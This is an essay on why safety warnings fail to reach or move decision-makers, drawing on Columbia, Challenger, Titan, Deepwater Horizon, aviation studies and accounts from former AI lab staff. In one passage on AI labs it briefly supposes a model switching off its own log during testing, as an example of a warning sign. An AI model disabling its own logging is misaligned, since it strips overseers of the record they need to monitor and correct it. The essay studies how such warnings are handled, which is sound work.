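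Ham remembers it differently. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reports her saying that she had heard someone might want pictures and spent much of the day trying, without success, to find out who. In The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003), she says she did not learn who the engineers were, or what worried them, until weeks after the accident. If so, the request reached her without the engineers' names or reasons. The board thought managers should have judged the request on its merits instead of asking who had made it.

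The table places the main events under the three steps of escalation: raise, relay and act.

| Date | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Page asks Hale for pictures | Raise |
| 19 January | Rocha emails a manager to ask whether the crew will inspect the wing, and gets no answer | Raise, with no sign of a relay |
| 21 January | Rocha and a contractor's manager separately ask for pictures | Raise |
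| 21 January | Austin contacts the military | Relay |
| 22 January | Hale contacts the military, and Austin tells Ham | Relay |
| 22 January | Ham stops the request | Act |
| 22 January | Rocha drafts a stronger email but does not send it | Raise fails |
| 23 January | A flight director hears of Rocha's concern and calls it "a dead issue" | Relay fails |
| 24 January | Ham's team hears a short summary of the damage analysis | Relay, softened |
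| 29 January | A senior official accepts a military offer of pictures, but only at low priority, and nobody takes any | Act |
| Unknown | A manager refuses to be a "Chicken Little" | Relay fails |

Ham's decision is hard to classify because she had the power to act and did respond, but if she didn't know why the engineers wanted pictures, she never considered their actual warning. Most of the failures came after somebody had spoken up. Besides the three requests, the board counted eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, and in several, a manager heard about the pictures and did nothing. For example, NASA's highest-ranking safety official left the matter to the shuttle managers.

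### The "Chicken Little" remark

James Glanz and John Schwartz told Rocha's story in The New York Times on 26 September 2003, and the newspaper's editorial *Chicken Littles and Ostriches at NASA* summarised it the next day. About 30 engineers had chosen Rocha to speak for them, and he pressed shuttle managers at least half a dozen times. One manager said he refused to be a Chicken Little by raising alarms. Rocha complained that NASA was acting more like "an ostrich with its head in the sand".

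The editorial doesn't name the manager, date the conversation or include his account of it. The remark is also missing from the board's day-by-day account of the flight. The only evidence for it is apparently Rocha's memory of an argument he lost, though he had no obvious reason to invent the remark.

According to the editorial, the manager used "Chicken Little" to describe what he himself would become if he passed the warning on, not to describe Rocha. A team lead at an AI lab may have the same worry about forwarding an alarming test result.

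The remark could also have been a colourful way of saying that the foam was harmless. As in the experiments by Douglas and colleagues, disbelief may have come before the label, in which case he would have refused Rocha even if he had no such label to use.

There is better evidence that engineers feared mockery in general. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the board's investigators that they hadn't been more vocal because people who raised contrary views about safety risked "possible ridicule" from colleagues and managers. An anonymous member of the shuttle team told Wald and Schwartz that at NASA "the humiliation factor always runs high". Contractors called waiting for someone else to raise a problem "NASA Chicken". Joseph Grenny, a consultant who had worked with them, attributed this to the political and economic risks of slowing a project, so they feared more than embarrassment.

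These people were explaining themselves after seven deaths, and fear of ridicule is easier to admit than poor judgement. But their testimony is more relevant to hazard reports than the general recollections of MBA students, because it concerns a real hazard they knew about at the time. The team's members did ask for pictures, so fear did not keep them silent, though it may have affected how hard they pushed after managers said no.

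Colleagues sometimes discouraged the worried engineers without using any label. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers trusted, thought the foam had caused only damage that would need repair. When Boeing analysts asked him why they were working so hard if managers saw no danger, he replied that they were new and would learn from the exercise. In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, a set of slides for a NASA forum, Rocha (2011) recalls "shouting and angry talk" from people who opposed the requests.

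### The email that Rocha did not send

On 22 January, after learning that NASA would not seek pictures, Rocha wrote a much blunter email, which he printed and showed to a colleague but never sent. In it he called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", because severe damage in the worst place "could present potentially grave hazards". He asked to speak to the head of engineering before Ham's team next met, and quoted NASA's safety posters, which said "If it's not safe, say so".

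Rocha told the board that he didn't want to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the matter with Shack, and would defer to management's judgement. He gave much the same explanation five years later to Levin (2008), in *The Insider Who Knew*, saying that his finger had "hovered over the send key" but that a large organisation has protocol. He mentioned ridicule in neither account. His reason closely matches a rule that Detert and Edmondson found employees following without much thought, which is that you don't go over your boss's head. (NASA has since told engineers that they may email senior managers directly.)

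The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the pictures through her own department. The board reports that Rocha declined because the shuttle managers would still have to agree, and he doubted he could persuade them without definitive data. This is an example of futility. In the earlier inequality, p × b > c, b was enormous because he thought lives might be at stake, but he had come to see p as tiny. Conte and a colleague told the flight director anyway. According to a later version of Rocha's slides, published by NASA, someone approached the flight director at Rocha's request, so he may not have given up as completely as the board thought.

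He told Levin that by the following week he felt "pretty alone. And kind of crazy", because more and more people either thought the shuttle might be fine or were giving up. Yet most structural engineers at his space centre still wanted pictures. A label could have added to his sense of isolation, but being outnumbered would have been enough to cause it.

It is also unclear whether the email could have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied whether another shuttle, Atlantis, could have rescued them. If staff had worked around the clock, Atlantis could have been ready by 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have kept their air breathable until 15 February. The board thought a rescue conceivable if managers had known for certain before the seventh day of the flight that the damage might be catastrophic. Rocha wrote his email on the seventh day. The five-day margin might have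 allowed for some delay, but Page's request, on the second day, had left much more time for a rescue.

### How the warning became a reassurance

The Debris Assessment Team presented its findings early on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting the flight. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team stressed how uncertain the analysis was, but concluded that it did not show a threat to the crew's safety. The team had considered a slide asking for pictures, but left it out.

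An hour later McCormack summarised the findings for Ham's team without the slides. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty", but that the analysis did not point to a burn-through. Ham restated this as meaning that the tiles might need repairs after landing. The official minutes did not mention the debris. Edward Tufte, a Yale professor who studies the presentation of evidence, called the process "a double filtering", because the summary lines on Boeing's slides were already more optimistic than the details beneath them.

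Other engineers also softened what they passed on. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at another NASA centre, arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group, including Rocha, but showed the worst ones only to his own managers and a few selected engineers. The board criticised this but did not report his reason. He may have feared looking alarmist or thought the worst cases too unlikely to be worth circulating.

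By then the engineers themselves were formally reassuring managers. On 26 January Rocha reviewed the last part of Boeing's analysis, accepted it, and wrote to his managers that there was no safety issue, but added that Ham probably had the false impression that all the work had been finished by 24 January. The next morning a manager asked him and several colleagues whether they agreed that the shuttle was safe, and they all said yes.

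Rocha later thought that the team could have done better even without pictures. In his 2011 slides, he used the foam's size and speed to calculate that the peak force on the wing was thousands of pounds, enough to break a panel on its front edge. The team could have sent up a much stronger warning if it had done this short calculation, and fear of a nickname doesn't explain why nobody did it.

### Foam, schedules and unclear responsibility

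Shuttle managers had seen foam hit the shuttle for more than 20 years. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, workers had to replace more than 300 tiles after Columbia's first flight in 1981, and engineers said they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had known how much debris would fall. But the shuttles kept landing safely. FlightGlobal reported that Sally Ride, a former astronaut on the board, said "people got used to tile damage" and saw similarities to the Challenger accident of 1986.

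In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had dented equipment on one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA let the next shuttle fly without fixing the problem, partly because no foam strike had endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. That record didn't rule out a serious risk. Even if foam had a 1 in 50 chance of causing fatal damage on each flight, there would be about a 10% chance (0.98 to the power of 112) of no such damage in 112 flights. Ham herself told her boss during Columbia's flight that the reasoning for flying "was lousy then and still is".

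Ham seems to have been concerned mainly about the next launch, which was about a month away and which she was due to help manage. Under NASA's rules, if the foam was a serious problem, that launch would have to wait, and a delay could hold up construction of the International Space Station. She also worried that turning Columbia to photograph its wing would interrupt the crew's experiments. The board did not claim that she knowingly put the schedule ahead of the crew, but she had reasons to hope that the foam was harmless.

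Responsibility for the damage assessment was unclear. According to Rocha, his team asked "who owns us?" and never got an answer. Partly because of this, he sent his request for pictures through the engineering department instead of the channel for flights in progress, and managers thought the engineers wanted the pictures but didn't need them. The team then heard that NASA was not seeking pictures and assumed this was the reply to its own request, but it was partly a reply to Hale's.

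Managers also told the team they would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory" need, but the engineers could not show this need without pictures. Rocha compared this to hearing a car crash outside and having to decide whether to call an ambulance without looking out of the window.

Each of these explanations accounts for more of the recorded events than the "Chicken Little" label does. The board made 29 findings about decisions during the flight. Several concern unclear channels, habit and the burden of proof, and none mentions ridicule. In *Why The Accident Occurred*, the board also warned against stopping at one person's mistake, as an account that blamed only the unnamed manager's refusal would.

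If he had passed the warning on, Ham would probably have stopped it, as she did the requests from Hale and Austin that reached her by other routes. It might have fared better, though, because Ham says she was looking for the person who wanted the pictures, and a manager could have told her that Rocha and some 30 engineers needed them, and why. The case shows that someone who could have relayed a warning gave a label as his reason for not doing so, but it doesn't establish that the label determined his decision or the crew's fate.

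### "Foamologists"

Sean O'Keefe, then the head of NASA, dismissed people who kept talking about foam as "foamologists", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Curious Outsiders Get the Jump on NASA*. The newspaper gives no exact date for the remark but places it in the investigation after the accident, so it cannot have discouraged anyone from warning about the wing while Columbia was in orbit.

O'Keefe had some technical support for his doubts. On 5 February, NASA moved away from the theory that foam was the main cause (Dunn, 2003, *NASA backs away from foam as root cause of disaster*). O'Keefe was more even-handed in public, saying, "There is no favorite theory" (Herald-Standard, *Columbia inquiry focusing on foam insulation*).

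A NASA engineer who suspected foam might well have kept quiet after hearing O'Keefe, the agency's head, make fun of the idea, though there is no record of one who did. The accident board, however, concluded that the foamologists were right. O'Keefe had appointed the board within about 90 minutes of the accident, but its chairman, the retired admiral Hal Gehman, won support in Congress for keeping the inquiry independent of NASA.

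## Do other disasters and speak-up studies show the same pattern?

The "Chicken Little" remark makes Columbia unusual. People also gave warnings before the losses of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010 and the Titan submersible in 2023. Pejorative labels appear in only one of these three cases, and in that case the warning still reached the person in charge.

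| Disaster | Raised? | Relayed? | Acted on? | Label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Yes, by the booster maker's engineers | To mid-level NASA managers, but no higher | The mid-level managers backed the launch | None documented |
| Titan | Yes, by a senior employee | Straight to the chief executive | The company fired the employee | "Troublemaker" and "anti-project", by his own account |
| Deepwater Horizon | Only in part | Workers feared taking problems to head office | Unclear | None documented |

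### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Cold stiffens rubber, and the forecast for the night before the launch was as low as 18°F. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, compared sealing a cold joint to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

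The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the Thiokol engineers' warning hour by hour. The engineers met at about 2:30 p.m. the day before the launch, after hearing the forecast, and raised a specific hazard. By that evening they were on a conference call with the NASA managers responsible for the boosters, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, gave them the company's backing by recommending against a launch below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the seals had flown.

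NASA's managers objected to the recommendation. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Asked to put a number on the danger, Boisjoly said he couldn't. Thiokol's executives then left the call to talk among themselves. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund agreed to the launch.

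Mason was telling Lund to stop judging the matter as an engineer, though his phrase wasn't an insult. Lund blamed a reversed burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol also had a commercial reason to give way. According to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*, the company's $800 million contract with NASA was up for renewal that year.

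Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle office at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then decided not to pass the warning to the officials above him, although his deputy had urged him to. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, phoned one of those officials late that night about rough seas where ships were due to recover the boosters, but didn't mention the seals. He told the commission that the seals were an issue for his own level of management and that the issue had been resolved. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

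Earlier warnings had stopped at the same level. Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of seal damage, for six flights in a row without his superiors knowing. His project also didn't class the damage as an "anomaly", so it never entered the system for reporting problems upward. Labeling did help block escalation here, but the label applied to the damage, not to the person reporting it.

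When Thiokol's executives returned to the call and recommended launching, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager who had opposed the launch, told The Public's Radio that he still regrets not saying there was a dissenting view. Boisjoly described deference and futility when he told the commission that he respected management's right to decide and saw "no point" in doing more. Hardy's "appalled" is the nearest thing to mockery in the testimony. Mason said the remark made little difference to him, but thought it had probably affected the junior engineers more.

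Thiokol treated Boisjoly badly afterwards. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he recalls that a senior executive rebuked him for "airing the company's dirty laundry" after he gave the commission his internal memos. The same executive had secretly ordered staff to keep him away from NASA. Boisjoly went on sick leave in July 1986 and never returned, while some people who had stayed silent were promoted. Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* quotes a newspaper obituary saying that colleagues and managers shunned him. His ally Allan McDonald fared better. Members of Congress threatened Thiokol's future contracts, and the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joints, though Boisjoly thought McDonald had little real authority.

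Boisjoly doesn't mention anyone calling him names. Thiokol punished him for testifying after the Challenger disaster, so the punishment can't explain what anyone did the night before the launch. It could have taught colleagues who saw it to keep quiet about the next problem.

### Titan

The Titan submersible imploded on 18 June 2023 during a dive to the wreck of the Titanic. All five people aboard died, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, which built the submersible. Five years earlier, David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, had written a report criticising the first version of Titan. He then argued his case to Rush and other executives in a meeting that lasted hours. According to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*, the company fired him immediately afterwards.

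Lochridge took this warning directly to Rush, with no intermediaries to soften it. Rush had the power to act on it but rejected it.

Lochridge told the US Coast Guard in 2024 that he was known as a "troublemaker" because he was so outspoken about safety (Deliso, 2024, *OceanGate whistleblower says he had 'no confidence' in development of Titan sub*). He also testified that OceanGate had fired him for being "anti-project", Good Morning America reported. According to the company's documents, however, he and Rush were "at an impasse" over the hull.

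"Troublemaker" is one of the labels that office workers in the 2003 interviews feared, but it didn't stop Lochridge from speaking. "Anti-project" is closer to "decel", because it describes an objection to one hull as opposition to the whole project. Lochridge rejected that description, telling the hearing that he had wanted to dive to the Titanic, "but dive it safely".

After losing his job, Lochridge went to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that handles retaliation complaints. OSHA passed his safety concerns to the Coast Guard in February 2018, more than five years before the implosion. OceanGate asked him to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 in legal costs, which he says he never paid. Lochridge believes the deaths might have been prevented if OSHA had investigated. OSHA says in The Pulse of NH's *OceanGate whistleblower says he had 'no confidence'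 in development of Titan sub* that it referred his allegations promptly.

In its 2025 report, quoted by CBS News, the Coast Guard called OceanGate's safety culture "toxic" and said the company used firings and "the looming threat of being fired" to discourage safety concerns. An employee who had watched Lochridge lose his job would have had good reason to keep quiet even if nobody had been called a troublemaker. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* reproduces the report's section on culture, which also describes a disconnect between the company's stated safety protocols and its actual practices.

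Tony Nissen, a former engineering director, testified that he did speak up, telling Rush "I'm not getting in it", according to ABC News' *A key employee who called the Titan unsafe will testify*. He said there had been "100%" pressure to get Titan into the water, but denied that this had compromised safety decisions.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Transocean owned the rig and leased it to BP. About five weeks before the explosion, two Lloyd's Register inspectors spent several days aboard, interviewing at least 40 Transocean workers individually and in groups, according to the law firm Parker Waichman. Transocean had commissioned the survey to understand its safety culture.

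Almost all the workers felt able to raise concerns, and expected action on them, if they were "within the immediate control of the rig", as quoted in Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010). But raising a matter that managers in Houston would have to deal with seemed to risk reprisal. A researcher at an AI lab might likewise be comfortable telling her team lead about a fault but afraid to tell the chief executive.

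Fewer than half of the workers felt they could report without reprisal actions that had led to a risky situation, such as forgetting a task or dropping an object from a height. One wrote of being petrified of dropping something because they could be fired for it. These workers feared punishment for their own mistakes, whereas an engineer who finds a fault in someone else's model would be reporting another person's, though she may also fear for her job.

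*Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010) reports that some workers in the survey also thought drilling was taking priority over planned maintenance. A separate assessment found that important parts had not been fully inspected since 2000, though guidelines called for a full inspection every three to five years. Some of these parts were in the blowout preventer, a device for sealing a well in an emergency.

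None of this proves that fear caused the explosion. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) cites research linking the blowout to contractors who did not raise concerns about a pressure test. The Lloyd's survey covered Transocean's own workers and can't show why anyone kept quiet about that test. But the workers answered before the explosion, so it can't have influenced their answers.

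### How often flight crews speak up

Some researchers have measured how often people speak up, rather than studying a single disaster. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 airline crew members from the cockpit and the cabin. The crew members reported staying silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up. Pursers, who lead the cabin crew, and first officers were silent most often.

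The main reasons for staying silent were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. Labels were not a main category, although someone who worries about damaging a relationship may be worrying about what colleagues will call her. The finding about pursers may matter most for relaying warnings. A purser who hears about a strange noise from a flight attendant has to decide whether to bother the captain, much as a team lead decides whether to bother an executive.

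Noort and colleagues used recordings, which don't depend on memory. They collected transcripts from 172 aviation accidents between 1962 and 2018 and coded 14,128 turns of conversation among the flight crew, noting each time someone raised a hazard and how the others responded. In all but two accidents, at least one crew member spoke up. On average, about one turn in seven raised a hazard.

Noort and colleagues contrast the share of accidents in which somebody spoke up with earlier research, in which people raised only about 44% of their concerns. They conclude that accidents don't necessarily come from a lack of speaking up. But the two figures measure different things, because Noort and colleagues counted flights on which anyone raised any hazard, even one unrelated to the crash. If a crew has eight worries and voices each with a probability of 44%, the chance that they voice at least one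 is 1 − 0.56⁸, or about 99%, which is very close to the share of accidents in which somebody spoke. Crews could therefore speak up on nearly every flight and still keep more than half of their worries to themselves.

Responses to warnings varied. In 82 accidents, all the coded responses were favourable, while in 33 the crew repeatedly ignored or dismissed warnings. Aboard Kalitta 808, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the others were trying to spot a strobe light near the runway. The plane stalled and crashed. This could happen without anyone thinking badly of the engineer, because the others were busy looking for the light. On SAS 751, the crew understood the first officer's warnings but couldn't fix engines damaged by ice.

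Junior crew members spoke up less on flights where others listened poorly, but the link explained only about 5% of the differences between flights. The study also can't show how often pejorative labels came up, because its coding had no category for mockery. A captain who said "Now it's okay" and one who called the first officer a worrier would both have counted as disagreeing.

Noort and colleagues also mention a hospital case, the death of Elaine Bromiley, a patient whose airway was difficult to manage. Someone had raised concerns about the airway, but others dismissed them. In many of the cockpits, too, someone had given a warning and it failed.

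### What accident inquiries leave out

Investigators study accidents, so they rarely see warnings that managers heeded or ignored without harm. Noort and colleagues had the same problem because airlines closely guard their data on normal flights and near misses. The researchers' collection would not include a flight on which the first officer said "go around" and the captain promptly did so.

This can badly distort the picture. Suppose engineers object to 100 launches, and their fears are correct in 10 cases.

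| | Engineers right | Engineers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Managers delay the launch | 8 | 30 |
| Managers launch anyway | 2 | 60 |

In this invented example, managers heed eight of the ten correct warnings, and 60 of the 62 warnings they overrule are mistaken. Only two launches end in disaster. Investigators would find that managers had overruled a correct warning both times, and the public might conclude that managers never listen. Investigators who studied only the two disasters couldn't rule out numbers like these.

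Labels raise the same problem. If managers called the engineers "Chicken Littles" before half of the 100 launches, regardless of whether they then decided to launch, the phrase would turn up in about half of the inquiries and look like a cause. To tell whether it was, researchers would need to know how often managers used the phrase and then delayed the launch anyway, and nobody has that figure for NASA.

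The bias can also hide labels. Investigators look for broken parts and missed decisions, and may never record a joke made in a corridor. The lack of a documented label for Challenger or Deepwater Horizon is therefore only weak evidence that nobody used one.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. On the first call about Challenger's seals, Reinartz's deputy heard Thiokol recommend a delay, while Reinartz heard only questions that needed looking into. Boisjoly himself had accepted flying with damaged seals at normal temperatures. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the concerns. That may well be true, but by then he knew that the launch had killed seven people.

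William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, did not accept the commission's criticism. "I do not view the process to be flawed," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*. *Power to Explore*, a history of the center, says the commission thought managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident, and that this interpretation has dominated discussion ever since.

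Documents written before an accident are less vulnerable to hindsight. Six months before Challenger's last flight, Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if nobody fixed the seals. Investigators can't have added that warning afterwards, but engineers may have written equally alarming memos about parts that never failed.

### How closely these cases resemble an AI lab

Everyone on the Challenger call understood that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle, but they disagreed about how likely that was. At an AI lab, people may disagree about whether there is a hazard at all. One engineer may see a model switching off its own log as an early sign of something dangerous, while her manager sees a quirk of the test. When they agree less about what counts as evidence, the manager may rely more on his opinion of her general views, and a label would influence him more.

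Measurement is also harder in some ways for AI labs. NASA could recover its boosters and examine the soot, and engineers could test a cold seal in a rig. A lab can easily rerun 200 tasks, but it may not know whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. Even with their physical evidence, Thiokol's engineers couldn't say how likely a failure was. An AI researcher who is told to prove that a model will cause harm could be in the same position.

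Challenger broke apart little more than a minute after launch, proving Boisjoly right. A warning about AI might take years to prove right or wrong, so an engineer could struggle to lose a reputation for alarmism.

Pilots have an unusually strong reason to speak up because they are aboard the plane. Noort and colleagues suggest that people voice concerns more readily when they are in mortal danger. A researcher testing a model is usually in no immediate danger, much like Boisjoly, who was in Utah when Challenger took off from Florida. She would therefore probably speak up less readily than the pilots in the cockpit recordings.

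There was also no public movement warning about O-rings for Thiokol's managers to mock. An AI engineer who reports a fault, however, may remind her colleagues of a political argument they already have opinions about, so even though labels were rare in these disasters, they may still do harm in a lab. The best parallel is OceanGate, where Lochridge's objection to the hull apparently marked him as an opponent of the project.

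## What do people who left AI labs say happened to their warnings?

Several people who left OpenAI or Anthropic have described what they warned about and how the company treated them. The specific warnings they describe usually reached someone with power, who overruled the warning or punished the person who gave it. Only one of them reports an insult aimed at a warning, and the word was "racist".

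### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises a June 2024 podcast interview in which he said he had written an internal memo about the company's security. The memo argued that it was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing OpenAI's models or key technical secrets. He said he showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later, he said, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

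The directors then pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, and the leaders were very unhappy that he had gone to the board. Human resources gave him an official warning. He said in the interview that someone there had told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later. He says the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning. The immediate cause was that he had shared a different document, about safety and security measures, with some outside researchers, which OpenAI considered a leak. He says he had removed anything sensitive, and that the line the company objected to, about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, repeated what it had already published. OpenAI did not answer Transformer's questions, but a spokeswoman told The New York Times a month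 later that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

OpenAI may have had other reasons to dismiss Aschenbrenner. A company lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had been doing when the board fired Altman. He was one of the few employees who hadn't signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Executives who already doubted his loyalty might have wanted him gone even if he had never written about security.

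His warning got further than most. He took it to the board himself so that no intermediary could soften it, and he persuaded directors to question management. HR called his concern racist only after all this, so the label can't have stopped that memo, though it could have stopped the next one. In most offices, being called "racist" is much worse than being called a "doomer", and HR's use of the word here would cover anyone who worried about Chinese spies, however good their evidence.

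Aschenbrenner says leaders were angry that he had shown his memo to the board. Colleagues who heard his story might also have concluded that a security memo is fine as long as it goes no further than their boss. Rodney Rocha left his strongest email about Columbia unsent because he, too, did not want to jump the chain of command.

### Jan Leike and the missing computing power

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, and both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

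Leike's most concrete complaint was about computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team was "struggling for compute" and found it hard to get its research done, according to Lawfare. Tech Brew cites a later report in The New Yorker that the team received only about 1% to 2%. The promise covered four years, so a slow start would not have broken it, but OpenAI dissolved the team in the first year, almost as soon as its two leaders had left.

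Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Two years later, he told The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit much "traditional AI-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones. His wording is a little dismissive, though he was describing his own taste and did not apply a pejorative label to anyone.

Leike led a team and argued with the people who controlled the budget, but he lost. Some of OpenAI's executives may have discounted what he said because they thought of him as a doomer, but nobody has reported hearing him described that way. People who sided with Altman did portray Sutskever as one to The New Yorker. Executives can also prefer products to safety research without thinking badly of the researchers. Even if the label played no part, the shortage of computing power could have reduced the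 number of warnings, because a team that can't run its experiments finds fewer hazards to report.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a month before Leike, came closer to describing people staying silent. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of human-level AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what could be published. He was talking about papers for outsiders, which a company may block even if its executives read them in full, and he blamed public relations rather than mockery. Still, a researcher who knows she can't publish a finding has one less reason to look for it.

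### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted his farewell letter to colleagues, in which he warned that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he didn't say why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions".

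That sentence could refer to an ignored warning or to the ordinary compromises of a busy company. Without knowing which values gave way, or when, readers cannot tell whether he raised a warning or whether anyone acted on it. His letter is not enough to prove that Anthropic suppresses warnings.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, gave more specific reasons when she resigned the same week. In an essay for The New York Times, she cited "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate the people who confide in it. She argued mainly that once OpenAI depends on advertising revenue, it will have a reason to loosen its own rules (Tech Brew, 2026). The company had given assurances that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

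Hitzig objected to a policy that executives had already chosen and announced, so they almost certainly knew about the issue, whether or not she raised it with them herself. They either judged the risk differently or weighed it against money, and either would explain their decision without a pejorative label playing any part. Her objection also had little to do with extinction, so "doomer" would have been an odd word for anyone at OpenAI to dismiss her with.

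Tech Brew also mentions a researcher still at Anthropic who told The New Yorker that he often wonders if "maybe we should just stop". This is a very clear statement of the "decel" position, and someone who feared that label from his colleagues would probably not have said it to a magazine.

### Jacob Coxon on sounding sensible

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. The same day, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

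Coxon, who worked at two frontier labs, wrote that many senior people at the labs choose their words for journalists "to sound sensible", but that in private he heard them admit to being afraid, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This bears directly on labels because it is first-hand testimony that influential people tone down what they say about danger to protect their reputations. Some climate scientists have said similar things about their own caution.

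But the softening he describes happens when people talk to journalists. Inside the company he evidently heard the fear without the softening, or he couldn't have reported it. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a WIRED interview in which he said that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". A junior engineer whose colleagues talk like that has little reason to worry that they will think she is a doomer.

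Coxon was also describing general views about the future, and people may be vague about those but exact about a faulty monitor. Executives also have reasons other than reputation to choose mild words. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing in June, and its lawyers presumably didn't want anyone to frighten investors. The habit could still spread inside the company, though nobody has reported this happening. A team lead who hears her director say something much darker at lunch, then reads the director's soothing remarks in a newspaper, may decide that she should write to senior people in the same soothing way.

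Coxon does not claim that anyone suppressed a warning of his. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners in overseeing its models. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought that researchers saw the hazards clearly and carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. If he is right, the labs' main problem is that people who know the hazards keep going, and better reporting would do little to change that.

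He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood them but were locked in a race (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). That would make staff at OpenAI harder to convince with an alarming report than staff at Anthropic. Few people have worked on model training at both companies, so his comparison is somewhat useful, though four months is a short time to judge Anthropic.

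Coxon told Axios that the word "doom" was "kind of silly" because serious industry leaders had said publicly that AI might cause human extinction. Fortune nevertheless put the label in a headline about him within two days, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), though the article was mainly about why he reached so many more people than earlier and more senior critics had.

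Huamani (2026) asked both companies for comment for *‘Gambling with our lives’*, and neither immediately answered. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed where the two conflicted, and two of its current employees publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote.

### Three dismissals and an essay

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, and that the dispute involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026) and that it had not fired them for reporting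 safety problems (the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职*, 2026).

As in Aschenbrenner's case, OpenAI said that staff had mishandled information, while onlookers suspected that it wanted to be rid of critics. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wrote that everything depended on what kind of information the three had shared, which OpenAI hadn't said. Most companies would have fired them for giving an evaluator the details of a dangerous capability without permission, but the dismissals look much worse if they gave the evaluator evidence of a hazard that OpenAI was ignoring.

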